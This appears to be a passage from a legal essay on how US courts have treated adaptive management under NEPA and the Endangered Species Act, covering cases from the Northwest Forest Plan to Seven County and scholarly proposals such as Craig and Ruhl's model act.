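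The Northwest Forest Plan of 1994 allows logging in the range of the northern spotted owl while protecting the owl, salmon and hundreds of other species. For some of these species, agencies must survey a site before logging. In *Oregon Natural Resources Council Action v. U.S. Forest Service* (1999), environmental groups argued that the agency had skipped required surveys before a timber sale, and that new findings about forests, wildlife and water quality called for a supplemental environmental impact statement. The court agreed about the surveys and sent the sale back. It rejected the second argument, partly because the plan had anticipated new information and provided a way to respond to it. Another judge of the same court reached a similar result in 2001.

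*Klamath Siskiyou Wildlands Center v. Boody* (2006) shows that agencies cannot rely on adaptive provisions for every change to a plan. The Bureau of Land Management had downgraded the protection of the red tree vole, a rodent that spotted owls eat, and had then planned timber sales without surveying for voles. It argued that the plan's adaptive provisions allowed the change. The Ninth Circuit disagreed and blocked the sales, because the Federal Land Policy and Management Act required the Bureau to amend the plan formally to make such a change. Hart, Glicksman and Peyronnin point out in a 2018 memorandum, *Adaptive Management and NEPA in the Courts*, that the Bureau had in effect adopted an option it had rejected earlier, when much of the relevant data was not yet available. In 2005 a district court had likewise set aside an attempt to drop the survey requirement from the whole plan, because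 the agencies had not properly analyzed the consequences.

An agency can therefore act on its monitoring results without redoing the original study, provided the study anticipated that kind of response. It has much less freedom to remove the monitoring. This distinction seems sensible, since the surveys helped justify logging under uncertainty.

### How specific the promise must be

Most NEPA disputes over adaptive management concern how much an agency must decide in advance. Hart and colleagues found that courts tend to uphold plans that describe the monitoring, the thresholds at which the agency would consider a change, and the measures it could then take.

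In *Powder River Basin Resource Council v. Bureau of Land Management* (2014), a district court upheld a plan for oil and gas development around a Wyoming elk herd. The Bureau had adopted seven measurable standards, including herd size, calf survival and the amount of secure habitat. If the standards were not met, a monitoring team would choose from six measures, such as closing unnecessary roads. The Bureau had also cited research on why elk avoid roads.

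In *Natural Resources Defense Council v. U.S. Army Corps of Engineers* (2006), another district court rejected the Corps' plan to deepen channels in New York Harbor while the EPA was working on contaminated sediment there. The Corps promised to monitor and to reconsider its dredging methods if necessary, but it set no standard for judging the results and named no alternative methods.

Neither plan dictated a particular response, which the ESA might have required. NEPA requires less, especially in a full EIS, where an agency only has to discuss how it might reduce the harm. If the agency skips the EIS because its precautions will keep the harm below a significant level, it has to show that the precautions will work. Ruhl and Fischman therefore think a/m-lite is safer in an EIS. In *Theodore Roosevelt Conservation Partnership v. Salazar* (2010), for instance, the D.C. Circuit upheld an EIS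 for gas drilling on more than 270,000 acres in Wyoming. The Bureau of Land Management had set performance goals and attached a thirteen-page list of measures to choose from for each drilling plan. The court called adaptable measures "a responsible decision" given the uncertainty.

An EIS can still contain too little analysis. In 2009, the Ninth Circuit ruled against a Nevada gold mine expansion that threatened to dry up springs and streams. Under the EIS, the company would prepare a detailed plan if monitoring showed a problem, but the EIS did not assess whether any such plan could work.

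Hart and colleagues report that agencies have won on adaptive management more often than they have lost, which seems to contradict the earlier count. The difference may come from what each study counted. Ruhl and Fischman recorded whether the government won the case, including cases it lost for other reasons. Hart and colleagues examined rulings on the adaptive plan itself, mostly under NEPA, over several more years.

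In *Judging Adaptive Management Practices of U.S. Agencies*, Fischman and Ruhl (2016) extended their earlier review to all federal opinions published through January 1, 2015. They found that agencies had failed to state clear objectives and processes, set monitoring thresholds, or define what they would do when conditions crossed a threshold. These missing elements closely match what Hart and colleagues say a plan needs. Fischman and Ruhl also sharpened their definition of a/m-lite to distinguish it from ordinary passive adaptive management, which involves no experiments but still lets agencies learn from each round. A/m-lite lacks the repeated steps that make this learning possible. They concluded that judges had come to understand adaptive management well and often explained both what was wrong with a plan and how to fix it.

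### Endangered species after the first Delta rulings

The Fish and Wildlife Service replaced its rejected smelt opinion in 2008. This time it concluded that the water projects would jeopardize the smelt, and it limited how strongly the pumps could reverse the flow of two Delta channels, Old River and Middle River. The Service could adjust the limit within a range as conditions changed. The 2005 plan had not required anyone to act on a warning, but the Service now had "the final word" on the flow, according to a 2009 ruling quoted by Ruhl and Fischman.

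Water districts sued, and Wanger found the new opinion arbitrary too. In *San Luis v. Jewell* (2014), the Ninth Circuit reversed most of his decision. The majority held that the Service had adequately supported its flow limits, which were part of a monitoring system that took account of the whole smelt population. One judge dissented on the limits. The court also ruled that the Bureau of Reclamation had to prepare an EIS on the effects of adopting the opinion, so satisfying the ESA did not excuse the Bureau from NEPA.

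In December 2014 the same court reversed Wanger again, this time over a later salmon opinion. *San Luis & Delta-Mendota Water Auth. v. Locke* held that he had improperly admitted outside declarations and substituted his own analysis for that of the fisheries agency. The two appeals gave agencies more discretion on scientific questions, but they did not revive the 2005 smelt plan, whose main defect was that it contained no binding commitments.

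Courts have continued to reject vague commitments under the ESA. In *Greater Yellowstone Coalition v. Servheen* (2011), the Fish and Wildlife Service had removed Yellowstone's grizzly bears from the list of threatened species even though whitebark pine, whose seeds the bears eat, was declining. The agency relied partly on a promise to monitor and respond. The Ninth Circuit found the triggers and responses too vague, and wrote that it was "not enough to invoke 'adaptive management'" as an answer to scientific uncertainty.

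Triggers alone may not be enough for a plan to survive judicial review. In 2009 federal agencies added biological triggers to their plan for protecting salmon from the Columbia River dams. A district court rejected the plan's underlying biological opinion in 2011 because the agencies had not identified the habitat projects they would rely on after 2013.

*Center for Biological Diversity v. Bernhardt* (2020) concerned an artificial island for oil drilling off Alaska's north coast. The Fish and Wildlife Service had concluded that the project would not jeopardize polar bears, partly because of protective measures that later permits might require. The Ninth Circuit held that the Service could not rely on measures that were neither specific nor binding. By contrast, in *Nantucket Residents Against Turbines v. Bureau of Ocean Energy Management* (2024), the First Circuit upheld a biological opinion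 on a wind farm off Massachusetts. The precautions for right whales included a seasonal ban on driving piles into the seabed, which is much easier to enforce than measures that might be required later.

### What changed in 2024 and 2025

The largest recent change affects NEPA. In *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025), the Supreme Court reversed a lower court that had set aside federal approval of an 88-mile railroad in Utah because the EIS included too little about the oil drilling and refining the line would encourage. The Court told judges to defer substantially to an agency's choices about the scope and detail of an EIS. It added that a flawed EIS does not by itself justify overturning a project's approval, unless there is reason to think the agency might have decided differently with a better one.

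Opponents of a thinly described adaptive plan will probably find it harder to win on NEPA claims alone. Rulings like the Nevada mine decision, which depended on how fully the EIS had assessed future remedies, are the most likely to lose force. *Boody* is less likely to, because it also rests on the duty to amend a land use plan, which comes from a different statute.

The rules behind these cases have also changed. In 2025 the White House withdrew the government-wide NEPA regulations, which had defined tiering, but tiering now has a basis in the statute. A 2023 amendment lets an agency rely on a broad study for five years without reviewing it again, unless substantial new circumstances or information arise. After that, the agency must check that the analysis and its assumptions still hold. The amendment suits adaptive management fairly well, because it makes the agency revisit old assumptions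 without necessarily starting over. The duty to supplement an EIS also has support outside the withdrawn regulations, because the Supreme Court tied it to NEPA's purpose of preventing uninformed action in *Marsh v. Oregon Natural Resources Council* (1989).

In 2025, the Interior Department removed its rule on adaptive management, 43 CFR 46.145. The rule, adopted in 2008, encouraged the department's bureaus to use adaptive management where long-term effects were uncertain. It also told them to identify the range of responses that monitoring might lead to and to analyze the effects of those responses. Bureaus can still do this analysis, and the earlier cases suggest that they should, but challengers can no longer cite the rule against a bureau that does not.

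In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), however, the Supreme Court ended *Chevron* deference, the practice of accepting an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. Judges now decide for themselves what a statute means, although they must respect any discretion Congress has given the agency. Courts still defer to an agency's forecast of how many ducks or smelt will survive, but they give much less deference to its claim that the law lets it set duck limits by memorandum.

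None of this removes the ESA's substantive standard. *Seven County* concerned NEPA, which prescribes only procedure, and the NEPA regulations never defined jeopardy. A smelt plan like the one from 2005 would face much the same objection today. The wildlife agencies tried to soften that objection in 2019 with a regulation providing that protective measures built into a project need no "additional demonstration of binding plans". The polar bear opinion predated the regulation. After *Loper Bright*, a court applying the regulation would decide independently whether the ESA allows an agency to rely on nonbinding commitments.

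## What legal scholars propose, and the objections

The judge who rejected the Fish and Wildlife Service's 2005 smelt plan wanted it to require actions, but it offered meetings. Most legal scholars who write about adaptive management agree that agencies need room to revise their decisions. They disagree about what should hold an agency to its purpose when it has that freedom, and about how often the benefits of learning outweigh the drawbacks.

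### A harsh rule in the background

In a 2001 article, Doremus argued for suspicion of adaptive management under the Endangered Species Act (ESA). *Adaptive Ecosystem Management and Regulatory Penalty Defaults* (Karkkainen 2003) quotes her fear that the method could become "just another smokescreen" for agencies avoiding their responsibilities. She argued that agencies feel more concentrated pressure from the businesses they regulate than from the public they protect, and that they tend to overestimate how well their flexible measures work. She expected agencies to use any leeway to postpone controversial decisions, hand them to others, and interpret uncertain data optimistically. Citizens can sue most effectively when a statute sets clear obligations or limits, and a general promise to adapt gives them little to enforce.

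Karkkainen took these worries seriously, but he thought detailed fixed rules would prevent the learning that managing ecosystems requires. He proposed a penalty default, a harsh rule that applies unless the parties agree on an acceptable alternative. The idea comes from contract law, where a court may fill a gap in a contract with a term that one party dislikes. This gives that party a reason to disclose what it knows and negotiate a better term beforehand. In environmental regulation, the harsh rule also gives a business a reason to enter negotiations.

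His main example is San Bruno Mountain, just south of San Francisco, where the bargain went through four steps:

1. Developers wanted to build houses on land where several protected butterflies lived. The ESA's ban on harming listed species effectively stopped them.
2. To escape the ban, they offered to build less and to dedicate the remaining land as a public reserve. They would also pay permanently for clearing invasive plants, replanting native ones and burning the brush periodically.
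3. The Fish and Wildlife Service compared the offer with the ban. The habitat would shrink by about 13 percent, but the rest would support butterflies better. The ban alone required no restoration.
4. The Service accepted the reasoning but had no authority to approve the deal, so Congress created the permits for habitat conservation plans in 1982.

The developers had to produce the information because they needed the exemption. An official in Washington could hardly have written a rule specifying which burns that hillside needed. The claim that the butterflies benefited is less secure, because it rests partly on a study commissioned by the plan's supporters. That study found that brush and off-road vehicles would keep degrading the habitat even if nobody built there.

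The California gnatcatcher, a small songbird, provides better evidence that the threat made the difference. California had set up voluntary regional planning, hoping to avoid a federal listing of the bird, but the planning made little progress. After Interior Secretary Bruce Babbitt listed the gnatcatcher, landowners, local officials and conservationists in three counties negotiated plans that set aside thousands of acres.

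Karkkainen wanted stricter standards for permits. The ESA allows the Service to approve a plan that leaves a species slightly worse off, but he would require proof that the species would do better than under the ban. He also wanted continued monitoring and a right to reopen the agreement if the results fell well short. If the houses had already been built, the developer would pay compensation or make up for the damage elsewhere.

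An agency that both writes the harsh rule and negotiates exemptions from it could extort concessions. Karkkainen would therefore let courts reject demands that are not reasonably related to the statute's purposes, or that impose a burden grossly out of proportion to the public benefit. Regulated parties must also expect the agency to enforce the rule. Few landowners sought permits in the 1980s, probably in part because the understaffed Service rarely enforced the ban.

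He did not fully solve the problem of reliance. Learning requires short agreements that the parties can renegotiate, but developers bargain to get long ones. He suggested that some developers might accept the kind of open-ended relationship that manufacturers have with their suppliers. However, a manufacturer can change suppliers more easily than a developer can move a housing estate. Karkkainen (2006), in *Information-Forcing Environmental Regulation*, added a safeguard that increases the tension by having a central regulator keep the power to undo local arrangements that were failing.

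### When learning is worth the cost

A penalty default can get people to negotiate, but it doesn't make a river easier to understand. In a 2007 article on "learning while doing", Doremus pointed out that waiting for better knowledge protects nature when the decision is whether to allow a new harm. Waiting is much less attractive where current management is already doing damage, as it often is on dammed rivers.

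In *Adaptive Management as an Information Problem* (2011), Doremus supported adaptive management only under three conditions: managers must lack information that matters to their choice, have good prospects of getting it in time to use it, and be able to adjust afterwards. Nearly every natural system meets the first condition, but she thought enthusiasts had been careless about the second.

Her examples show how slow and uncertain learning can be. Scientists expected to need at least nine years to recognize how changes in farming affect water quality in the Chesapeake Bay. For the Gulf of Mexico, which receives farm runoff from the far larger Mississippi basin, it could take decades. On the Colorado River, managers released experimental flows from Glen Canyon Dam, and the humpback chub, a native fish, partly recovered, but so much else was changing that they could not confidently attribute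 the recovery to the flows. The third condition is easier to meet than it seems, because an agency that issues hundreds of permits to bury streams can learn from the early ones, even though it cannot take them back.

Doremus wanted managers to analyze the prospects and value of learning before they adopted adaptive management. For large, long or prominent programs, outside experts would review the analysis, and managers would revisit it periodically. This looks like another of the upfront studies that adaptive managers were trying to escape, but she replied that the analysis need not be precise or quantitative. It would also expose agencies that were using uncertainty to avoid decisions, and could identify barriers worth removing, such as poor data sharing.

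Doremus insisted that goals come from outside the adaptive process. Karkkainen, following the philosopher John Dewey, was willing to adjust goals as well as methods based on experience. Doremus objected that adaptive programs usually run through regular technical meetings, which attract people with a large stake and the money to hire experts. These participants may be competent to judge a flow experiment, but they have no mandate to decide how much a fish is worth.

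Her 2011 analysis assumes that managers act in good faith. She made this assumption to isolate the information problem, and said it was not always or even generally true. The binding commitments she favored in 2001 are still needed when managers do not act in good faith. In 2011 she also led a group of scholars who wrote *Making Good Use of Adaptive Management* for the Center for Progressive Reform, a research organization. They said that adaptive management had been prominent in US resource policy since the mid-1990s, and that advice on using it well was therefore overdue.

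### A separate track for adaptive decisions

Karkkainen (2005), in *Panarchy and Adaptive Change*, suggested that administrative law could run on two tracks, though he did not draft a statute. Agencies would ordinarily follow the familiar procedures for fixed rules. If an agency could justify the switch under well-understood standards, it would move to an adaptive track with different procedures and a duty to justify later changes of course.

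Ruhl and Fischman also advised Congress to require measurable goals, testable hypotheses and stated criteria for changing course, and to secure the funding, because they thought agencies could not abandon a/m-lite on their own without provoking the public, industry and the courts. Craig and Ruhl turned the two-track idea into a Model Adaptive Management Procedure Act, written for either Congress or a state legislature to adopt.

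Under the act, the park could choose the adaptive track for the lake with the motorboats and loons by adopting a rule through notice and comment, unless Congress had required or forbidden that track. The park would have to find, on the best evidence available, that the lake was a complex system whose response was hard to predict, that the park had a definable goal and more than one possible measure, and that it could monitor progress. The lake would also have to show observable responses within ten years. Loons nest every summer, so the lake would easily meet this requirement, but slow forestry experiments might not.

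The park would then write its plan, again through notice and comment, and would have to invite representatives of boaters, conservationists and other interested groups to help shape it. The plan would have to contain:

- goals for the lake, for the program and for each measure;
- known threats to those goals, and the park's uncertainties about them;
- the indicators the park would monitor, such as the number of chicks, and what a rise or fall in each would mean;
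- a way of telling whether the park's own measures had caused a change;
- the first measures, the results the park expected, and the responses that would lead it to adjust;
- "abort indicators", which show that the plan is failing badly, and "finished indicators", which show that its measures have worked;
- a schedule for publishing monitoring data at least every six months and a progress report at least every year.

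A plan could last up to five years, or longer if the park proved by clear and convincing evidence that it needed more time. Within that period, the park could cut the limit from 100 boats to 80 and raise it to 90 the next summer, following the plan, with no new comment period. Craig and Ruhl say the public should take part when an agency makes or remakes a plan, because comment on every adjustment would paralyze it. They apply the same timing to lawsuits:

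| What someone wants to challenge | When a court could hear the case |
|---|---|
| Choosing or leaving the adaptive track | Within 90 days of the final rule |
| A new plan | Within 30 days of the final notice |
| An ordinary adjustment under the plan | Not at all |
| Overdue monitoring data or reports | Once they are 60 days late, and only to order their release |
| Failure to stop when abort indicators appear | After 60 days' notice to the agency, on clear and convincing evidence |
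| The agency's decision to end a plan early because it is failing | Within 30 days of the notice |
| An abandoned plan | Only if the plan runs for at least three years and the agency has done nothing for two |

The park would have to end the plan if the chick count reached an abort level, unless it could attribute the count to a temporary shock. The plan would also end when it met the indicators for completion or when time ran out. A severe disruption that the plan had not anticipated, such as a natural disaster, could end it early too. In each case, the park would publish a notice and start on a new plan, explaining what it had learned and why it was changing its measures. The park could leave the adaptive management track if Congress directed it to, if it had met its goals and the results were stable, or if the method was clearly not working. If the park itself chose to leave, it would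 need another round of notice and comment, and opponents could sue.

Craig and Ruhl cite the Federal Reserve as a precedent for unreviewed adjustments, because its committee changes interest rates without notice and comment. In 1929 a federal appeals court said it would be "almost grotesque" for judges to correct the Federal Reserve's rates, since money markets could change from hour to hour. The analogy shows that Congress can exempt decisions from ordinary procedure when speed matters. It is a weaker argument for exempting decisions about a lake, which a judge would usually have months to review.

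### What the model act gives up

The act requires far more of a plan than courts have under NEPA, but it gives outsiders little power to make an agency follow one. Suppose the park promises to cut the number of boats if fewer than 12 chicks survive, and sets the abort level at five. The count falls to eight and the park does nothing. Nobody could sue over the broken promise until the park wrote its next plan, which might be years away. The provision on abandoned plans would not help, because a court would have to dismiss the case if the park had even collected data. The plaintiff would then have to pay the park's legal costs.

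Courtney Schultz and Martin Nie, who study natural resource policy, argued in 2012 for triggers that commit an agency in advance to a stated response. Craig and Ruhl cite them in support of abort indicators, but their model act makes only the most extreme trigger enforceable while a plan is running. That is a serious weakness for anyone who shares Doremus's suspicions. A legislature could fix it fairly simply by letting citizens sue when an agency ignores any trigger that its own plan describes as mandatory. The agency would still be free to make its other adjustments.

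The exemption from other laws is harder to defend. An agency choosing the adaptive track would still have to comply with NEPA and consult under the ESA. After that, no other statute could add "substantive or procedural" requirements to its plans unless the law authorizing the program allowed it. Read literally, this would lift the ESA's ban on jeopardizing a species, the standard the 2005 smelt plan failed to meet. Consulting earlier would be a poor substitute because the agency would not yet have written the plan. Craig and Ruhl offer the exemption in return for demanding planning duties. They note that a legislature could keep any requirement it wanted, and the ESA's substantive standard seems an obvious one to keep.

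Craig and Ruhl would also change the test that courts apply. In 2000, a federal appeals court rejected a fishing quota that had only an 18 percent chance of meeting its target. Craig and Ruhl suggest that adaptive management might suit such decisions better. Courts would then ask whether the plan was a reasonable experiment that made progress toward the goal, including progress in understanding. This test is sensible when a failed experiment means losing a season, but a badly depleted fishery could collapse even if managers learned a great deal.

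Bruce Pardy, a Canadian law professor, rejects the move toward flexible management altogether. In a published exchange with Ruhl on ecosystem management, which Doremus cites, he objected to how much discretion officials have over natural resources. On this view, better monitoring does not solve the problem, because people are entitled to know the rules beforehand, and an official who decides each case on its merits is not applying such rules. Oliver Houck, an environmental law scholar, became similarly suspicious because of the history of public lands. Karkkainen quotes his 1997 description of ecosystem management as "politics with a strong flavor of law-avoidance". Houck thought that loggers and other commercial users had repeatedly overridden statutes that relied on agencies' good intentions, and that only specific, mandatory rules would stop them.

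Ruhl (2009) defends adaptive management as a necessity in *It's Time to Learn to Live With Adaptive Management*, subtitled "Because We Don't Have a Choice". He began with President Obama's May 2009 order on restoring the Chesapeake Bay, which directed federal agencies to plan for adaptive management. Ruhl's argument works against someone who wants every decision fixed in advance, since a fixed rule based on a wrong forecast also does harm. It does not answer Houck, who could accept that the means must change and still demand a mandatory result. Under the ESA, courts already let an agency adjust its measures but require it to avoid jeopardy.

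### Whether law is the main obstacle

This drafting is based on the assumption that administrative law is a major reason agencies don't learn. A 2013 survey of practitioners by Melinda Harm Benson and Asa Bradman Stone supports that assumption, but the legal obstacles practitioners encounter may matter less than a lack of money.

Legal requirements can hinder adaptive management. Doremus reports that the Fish and Wildlife Service was reluctant to authorize experimental high flows on the Colorado River because they might harm the Kanab ambersnail. The Endangered Species Act's protection of one species discouraged an experiment that might have helped others.

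Other failures have little to do with procedure. Doremus cites Eric Biber, another environmental law scholar, on the cost of monitoring and the difficulty of separating the effects of human actions from natural variation. Her own example is water pollution permits. The Clean Water Act caps their terms at five years, which gives regulators a regular opportunity to add monitoring or tighten limits. But at the end of 2009, between 10 and 20 percent of permits, depending on the region, had run past their term while awaiting renewal, because agencies lacked the staff and money to review them. A five-year planning cycle under the model act could fall behind for the same reason.

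Glen Canyon Dam, which has had a formal adaptive management program since the 1990s, offers evidence for both sides. Lawrence Susskind and colleagues, whom Craig and Ruhl cite, concluded in 2010 that the program had failed to stabilize or improve the river below the dam after thirteen years and millions of dollars. They blamed repeated lawsuits, which the model act would limit, and the program's lack of clear goals, which an exemption from judicial review would not fix.

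Craig and Ruhl accept that adaptive management does not suit many, or even most, agency decisions. This makes their proposed act more reasonable but weakens the case for passing it. If few programs qualify, Congress could write a tailored procedure for each and provide the funding that Ruhl and Fischman asked for, without creating a general procedure that agencies might misuse.

Craig, Ruhl and colleagues argued again for the separate track in *A Proposal for Amending Administrative Law to Facilitate Adaptive Management* (2017), but no legislature seems to have created one. The nearest working equivalent is probably the duck hunting process that the Fish and Wildlife Service adopted in 2026 under existing law. It lets hunters comment on each memorandum, which the model act would not require for an adjustment, but the Service does not have to put the whole program through a new rulemaking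 every five years.

The Supreme Court's 2025 decision in *Seven County* also reduced what an agency would gain from the model act's relief from NEPA, because courts now defer so heavily to environmental studies. Relief from the ESA would be as valuable as ever, but that is the relief Congress has the best reason to refuse.
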